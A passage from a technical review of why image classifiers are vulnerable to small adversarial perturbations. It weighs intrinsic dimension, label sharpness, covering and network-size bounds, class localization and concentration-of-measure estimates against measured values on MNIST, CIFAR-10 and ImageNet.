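Robust classification was still possible at higher resolution. A network could average each block of pixels to produce a 64-pixel image, then classify that image. Averaging cannot increase an attack's largest pixel change or its mean squared change, so this network would resist these attacks at least as well as the one trained on 64-pixel images. The networks trained on large images could have learned this solution but didn't.

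CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before encoding it, so the encoder receives the same number of values whatever the original resolution. Yet the change needed to fool it fell by a factor of three as the original resolution increased. An attacker can produce only coarse patterns when CLIP enlarges a 64-pixel image, but can also produce fine ones when the original is larger. Control over fine patterns seems to matter more here than the size of the network's input.

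None of these experiments shows that a low k is harmful in itself, because they increase d while holding the content of the picture roughly constant. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of pixel space as resolution rises, which ought to make robust classification easier. They leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

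### Labels that change over short distances

Two datasets with the same dimension can differ in how close their classes are. Konz and Mazurowski also attacked the networks from their comparison of medical scans with ordinary images, and found that networks were less robust when trained on datasets with higher label sharpness, where images with different labels can be more alike. Networks trained on medical scans were substantially more vulnerable than those trained on ordinary images.

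If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust to perturbations larger than D/2 on both. High sharpness therefore limits how robust any classifier can be, whatever the intrinsic dimension.

That limit is probably too loose to explain why small attacks work. In the medical samples, the closest pair with different labels was about 4,000 brightness steps apart in the ℓ2 norm, so a boundary midway between them would be 2,000 steps from each. Changing all 150,528 values by two steps moves an image only about 780 steps in that norm. Sharpness alone therefore doesn't force a network to fail under such an attack, unless much closer pairs exist outside the samples. Medical scans also differ from ordinary photographs in many other ways, which might partly explain the association with sharpness.

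### The inputs that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of a different set, which contains every input that a network confidently assigns to a given CIFAR-10 class. For cats, this set includes cat photographs but also a vast number of patterns that look meaningless to a person. It has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class have roughly 10 to 20.

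Neighbour-distance estimators would need an impossible number of samples to find a dimension of 3,060. The *covariance participation ratio* is a measure that can return such large values. It uses the eigenvalues λ₁, ..., λ_d of the data's covariance matrix, which are the variances along d perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + ... + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + ... + λ_d²).

If the data vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. With variances of 4, 1 and 0, it is 25/17, or about 1.5.

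This ratio can differ greatly from the intrinsic dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its ratio is 2 because it extends equally in two directions. The ratio can also be much smaller than the intrinsic dimension. A dataset with a variance of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along each of 1,000 others has 1,001 dimensions, but its ratio is only about 1.2. A low ratio for photographs would therefore show that a few directions account for most of their variance, but not that the photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface.

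Attacks could be so easy because the set of images that a network assigns to a class has many dimensions. Suppose the set for cats were a flat subspace through the centre of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. The distance from a random point to a subspace of dimension q is about √(1 − q/3,072) times the point's distance from the centre. For q = 3,060, this factor is 6%, so nearly every image, including every truck, would be close to one that the network classifies as a cat. For q = 20, the factor is 99.7%. Salvatore and colleagues therefore argue that networks can't become robust until these sets have about as few dimensions as natural images do.

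They compared 18 networks and found that robust accuracy was higher where the accepted sets had fewer dimensions. But even the most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions, more than ten times the figure for natural images. The flat model doesn't explain why these networks can still be fooled, because its factor is 96% for q = 250, almost the same as for q = 20. Either real accepted sets are far from flat, or robustness depends on more than their dimension.

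The correlation across networks doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training could separately raise robust accuracy, by training a network to keep its label when an image changes slightly, and lower the dimension, since it may also make the network reject many meaningless patterns. Robustness could also cause the lower dimension, since a robust network cannot classify an input as a cat if it lies within the perturbation radius of a correctly classified truck. Networks that differ in robustness usually also differ in size, training data and ordinary accuracy, and 18 networks are too few to separate all these influences.

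A stronger test would directly change the dimension of the accepted sets. For example, one could train a network to reject meaningless patterns far from any photograph, without showing it small perturbations of real images. If its robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell, Salvatore and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

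## Do the measured numbers satisfy the theorems?

The theorems about when robustness is easy to achieve depend on quantities such as the intrinsic dimension k, the volume of a class and the strength of hidden variables. Researchers have estimated several of these on real images, so we can put their estimates into the theorems. Most of the theorems don't specify their constants. Setting the constants to 1 gives rough figures, so only very large differences are meaningful.

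### Covering the data

Some guarantees require a training example near every possible image. Covering a k-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^k of them, because each small ball has 1/2^k of the large ball's volume. The table applies this bound to low and high estimates of k. The low estimates are the MLE's values for 20 neighbours. The high estimates are the mean of one set of score-based estimates for MNIST and the GeoMLE estimate for CIFAR-10.

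| Dataset | Training images | k | Balls needed (2^k) | d/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 13 | 8,192 | 60 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 97 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 26 | 67 million | 118 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 43 | 8.8 trillion | 3,501 |

With the low estimates of intrinsic dimension, MNIST has enough images to halve the radius once, but halving it again would take 67 million. To halve it even once, CIFAR-10 would need about 1,300 times as many images as it has, and ImageNet about 7 million times as many. The shortfall may be larger, since estimates based on neighbour distances tend to be too low. Salvatore and colleagues treat their TwoNN values as lower bounds for this reason.

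Networks nevertheless classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. A cover is sufficient for learning but not necessary. The guarantee has to hold even if the labels in one small ball can't be predicted from the labels in the next, and the labels of photographs are evidently more predictable than that.

Far fewer training images can be enough when the data have more structure than a low dimension. Pal and colleagues study classes that each lie close to their own linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin. Their classifier needs enough training images that every image in the subspaces is a weighted sum of them. For a k-dimensional subspace, k images in independent directions are enough, so ten classes with k = 13 would need only 130 images. On MNIST, the classifier had guarantees against some perturbations for which randomized smoothing had none. But a curved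 13-dimensional surface can extend in hundreds of directions, and 13 images don't span it. The count of 130 therefore depends on the classes being flat, which an estimate of k doesn't measure.

### Network size

For classes 2r apart in the ℓ∞ norm and changes of up to ε per pixel, the upper bound of Li and colleagues is roughly (√d/(r − ε))^k weights, leaving out the factor of log d in the exponent. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so r can't exceed 0.5. Even with this most favourable value, the bound is enormous:

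- about 10^28 weights for MNIST, with k = 13 and ε = 0.3
- about 10^54 weights for CIFAR-10, with k = 26 and ε = 8/255
- about 10^125 weights for ImageNet, with k = 43 and ε = 4/255

Including the natural logarithm of d in the exponent would raise the MNIST figure to about 10^186. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a few hundred million weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any network anyone could build.

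For CIFAR-10, the lower bound on network size is too small to show that robust networks must be huge. Li and colleagues prove that some pairs of classes that are 2r apart on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space need a network of at least about (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2) weights. Robustness to changes of 8/255 requires classes at least 16/255 apart. At that distance, with k = 26, the bound for CIFAR-10 is about 145 weights, which every practical network exceeds. If the classes are more than 0.09 apart, the bound falls below one weight.

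With k = 96 and the same minimum distance, however, the lower bound is about 4 × 10^21 weights, far more than any existing network has. Whether the bound is trivial or prohibitive therefore depends on which estimate of k is used. Even the larger bound wouldn't prove that robust CIFAR-10 networks are impossible, because it applies to the hardest pair of classes on the surface, and real classes may be much easier to separate.

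Li and colleagues also prove that fitting a finite training set robustly takes far fewer weights. For N separated images with d pixel values each, a network with about N × d weights is enough, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of k. N × d is 47 million for MNIST and 154 million for CIFAR-10, which is comparable to the size of real networks. The result is consistent with practice, where adversarially trained networks can resist nearly all attacks on their CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new images.

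### The weakest hidden variable

In the latent model of Javanmard and Mehrabi, a large ratio d/k protects against ℓ2 attacks if all the hidden variables are equally strong. With the low estimates of k, the ratio is 60 for MNIST, twice that for CIFAR-10, and almost sixty times that for ImageNet. With the high estimate, the ratio for MNIST is only 8. In practice, robustness is easiest to achieve on MNIST and hardest on ImageNet, the reverse of what we would expect if d/k were decisive.

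For per-pixel attacks, the number of pixels cancels out, and an attack of size ε spoils at most a share 0.4·ε√k/s of the most accurate classifier's predictions, where s is the standard deviation of the pixel values. In CIFAR-10, s is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack of 8/255 could spoil at most 26% of the predictions if k is 26, and 49% if k is 96. In MNIST, s is about 0.31, and the usual attack of 0.3 is so large that the bound exceeds 100% even if k is 13.

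An undefended network does much worse than the CIFAR-10 calculation suggests. Salvatore and colleagues report a network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The formula applies to the best possible classifier, and the network may have learned a fragile one. The formula also assumes equally strong hidden variables, which is unrealistic for photographs because their variance is concentrated in a few directions.

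The theorem itself uses the smallest nonzero singular value of the map from the hidden variables to the pixels. If the weakest hidden variable contributes a hundredth of the average variance, this singular value is a tenth of what it would be if all the variables contributed equally, and the limit on spoiled predictions is ten times as large. For CIFAR-10, the limit would then exceed 100% even with k = 26.

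This makes the high estimates of k more troubling than the ratio d/k suggests. If digits vary weakly in many extra directions, as the score-based estimates suggest, these directions both raise k and lower the smallest singular value. However, a weak direction is harmful only if the classifier uses it. In the simplest version of the model, the optimal classifier ignores any hidden variable unrelated to the label, however weak that variable is. The theorem's condition can therefore fail for data on which robust classification is easy.

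### Dimension at the size of an attack

A theorem about attacks arguably needs the data's dimension at the scale of an attack. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a mean squared change of (8/255)², or about 0.001. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, gives 0.5²/3,072, or about 0.00008. These figures can be compared with the noise variances at which Guth and colleagues measured effective dimension.

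Both variances fall between 10^−5 and 10^−2, where the effective dimension ranges from very low to nearly full, depending on the photograph. For colour photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, the average effective dimension is about 3,300 out of 12,288 at the larger variance and, by interpolation, roughly half the total at the smaller. This would make d/k about 4 at the larger variance and 2 at the smaller, whereas the MLE implies 118 for CIFAR-10. The averages are upper bounds, and they apply only roughly to CIFAR-10 because the photographs come from ImageNet.

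There is therefore no obvious value of k to use in a theorem that assumes one k for the whole dataset. The largest effective dimension is close to d, which removes the benefit of low dimension, and the average is too low for densely textured photographs. A coarser scale may be appropriate for a covering argument, because the examples only need to be close together compared with the distance between classes. The low neighbour-distance estimates are more defensible in a covering argument than in an argument about which small changes lead off the surface.

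Matching the variances also makes the perturbations equal only in size. The effective dimension describes what happens to random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the direction that does the most damage. Two photographs with the same effective dimension could differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

The size of an attack also matters for Salvatore and colleagues' explanation, which is that attacks are easy because the inputs a network assigns to a given class fill almost all of pixel space. They model this set as a random ellipsoid in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when its dimension is low to about 50 when it is full, which correspond to distances of about 22 and 7. A change of 8/255 per pixel has an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7, so even at full dimension most random points would be too far from the ellipsoid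 for such an attack. The model correctly predicts that attacks get easier as the dimension rises, but it doesn't explain why attacks this small succeed.

### Localized classes

The localization condition is easier to check because it concerns volume. Pal and colleagues derive it from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a set to the volume of the same set after widening. Let A be the region of pixel space that a classifier assigns to one class, and let S be the part of A where no allowed attack can leave A. Widening S by every allowed attack gives a set that still fits inside A, so

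vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ vol(S)^(1/d) + vol(B)^(1/d),

where B is the set of allowed attacks. Pal and colleagues prove their theorem for ℓ2 attacks and mention that it extends to other norms. For per-pixel attacks, B is a cube with sides of 2ε. Since A has a volume of at most 1, the volume of S is at most (1 − 2ε)^d. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, this is less than 10^−86. A classifier can be robust on a class only if most of that class's images fit into such a tiny volume.

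This requirement corresponds to λ = 0.065, where λ is the negative logarithm of volume divided by d. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues computed λ from boxes around the classes of their three datasets. The table shows their average values of λ across classes for images of different widths in pixels.

| Dataset | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
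| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

Real images appear to satisfy this necessary condition by a wide margin. Even the least localized class at 32 pixels, pizza, has a λ of 0.66, ten times the required value. Using a completely different method, Guth and colleagues estimate that greyscale photographs fill one part in 10^4,670 of a 4,096-dimensional pixel space, which gives a λ of 2.6.

Some of the rise with resolution is probably an artefact. A 96 × 96 pixel image has 27,648 values, so even with 30,000 altered copies per class, the box is too thin along many axes. For independent random noise, by a standard calculation, this effect is about 0.4 at 96 pixels and almost nothing at 32. It could be larger for real images, because many copies come from the same original. Neighbouring pixels also become more alike at higher resolution, which shrinks the volume without making the classes easier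 to tell apart.

Much of the localization is not specific to a class either. The box around the whole VegSeed dataset has a λ of 2.31 at 96 pixels, compared with an average of 2.91 for its classes. Most of pixel space contains no pictures of seeds, which doesn't help to distinguish one kind of seed from another.

The measured volumes undermine one argument that robustness is impossible. Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved that small attacks must succeed on almost all images if each class is spread smoothly enough through a high-dimensional cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their values of λ into this theorem and found that it becomes vacuous. With λ = 0.8, it applies only when the mean squared change exceeds about λ/π, or 0.25, which means changing a typical pixel by about half the brightness range.

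Even when an impossibility theorem doesn't apply, learning a robust classifier can still take many examples. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also well separated, but their proof takes as given the sets that contain each class, which a learner would have to find from examples. Suppose a dataset consists of a million points, far apart, each randomly assigned one of two labels. The points have zero volume and an intrinsic dimension of zero, and a classifier that gives each point's label to everything near it is perfectly robust. But a learner that has seen half the points can only guess the labels of the other half, so it reaches about 75% accuracy overall. Neither localization nor low dimension limits the number of examples it needs.

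### How robust could a classifier be?

Another way to test the impossibility arguments is to measure how many images lie close to a classifier's errors. If a classifier mislabels 5% of images, an attacker can succeed on any image within ε of that error region. If every region that holds 5% of the images is within ε of nearly all the other images, no classifier with 5% error can be robust. This property, called *concentration of measure*, is bad for robustness, which requires localization instead.

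Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched MNIST and CIFAR-10 for error regions that gain few images when expanded by the attack size ε. For per-pixel attacks, they grouped images from the densest parts of the dataset into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a box and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They counted how many test images were in this region or within ε of it. For ℓ2 attacks, they built the error region from balls around training images. The table compares their regions with other groups' robust networks that have similar error rates on unperturbed images.

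| Dataset and attack | Error region | Region widened by ε | Robust error of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 norm of 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

The network for per-pixel attacks on MNIST came close to the estimated limit, but the other two did not. The true limits could be even more favourable, because a better search might find regions that spread more slowly. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true limit as the number of boxes T and the number of images grow together, with at least T⁴ images. For CIFAR-10 they used 40 boxes and 50,000 images, but 40 boxes would call for 2.56 million images, so the theorem gives little assurance at this sample size. For an error region of about 5%, the widened region covered 18% of test images but only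 14% of training images.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with an error region made up of everything on one side of a flat boundary. This raised the estimated limit on CIFAR-10's robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. They chose flat boundaries because they are optimal for some Gaussian data. If the Gaussian pixels are independent and have equal variance, the best boundary for per-pixel attacks depends on only one pixel.

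The one-pixel case shows why such regions can spread so slowly. If a classifier is wrong only when the top-left pixel is among the darkest 5%, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight steps can cause an error only when that pixel is already within eight steps of the cutoff. Real classifiers instead tend to fail on images that resemble another class, and those errors may spread much faster.

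*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that standard concentration can't give a realistic limit on robustness because it ignores the labels. The measurements of Mahloujifar and colleagues and Prescott and colleagues therefore show that the spread of images in pixel space doesn't by itself force classifiers to be fragile, but not that 93% is achievable. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a classifier whose errors fall in such a region may be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible.

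### The price in practice

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces an older version of its CIFAR-10 table. The two best networks in that table, both from 2023, have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69% and ordinary accuracies just above 93%. Each was trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand for every real training image. Newer networks may have higher scores.

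By comparison, the best robust accuracy without additional data was about 60% in 2022. The gain of 11 percentage points can't be credited to the synthetic images alone, because the networks and training methods also differed. There is no reason to think the 50 million images form a cover at half the radius, although their number is close to the 67 million balls such a cover takes at k = 26. They also aren't 50 million independent examples in the sense of the theorems, because an image generator can only produce variations on what it has learned from its own training images.

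Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained networks of different sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 images of different quality, using ten attack steps per image. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the total per image is roughly eleven times higher. To measure the value of new data, the experiments generated enough images for the networks to train on each one only once.

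More data and larger networks may not be enough for perfect robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacks produce images that also fool people. If a change of 8/255 can alter what a picture appears to show, the assumption that the classes are well separated fails for that picture. This failure might not be visible in the training set, because the closest pair of training images with different labels can be further apart than the closest pair that could exist.

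Robust learning needs much less data on MNIST. With the dataset's 60,000 real training images, the adversarially trained network in the table above reached 89.3% robust accuracy against changes of 0.3 per pixel, which is about 76 brightness steps instead of eight. This fits the lower estimates of k for MNIST, but digits, unlike photographs, can also be defended by rounding the pixel values.

Comparing the two datasets therefore can't show how k affects the amount of data that robustness requires. The experiments that varied k in generated dog pictures used ordinary training, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked their networks but varied the resolution rather than k. A direct test would train networks adversarially on generated pictures with different numbers of free variables and record how many pictures each network needs to reach the same robust accuracy. The distance between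 the classes would have to stay fixed, which may be difficult because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, reducing the dimension of data often also reduces the separation between classes.
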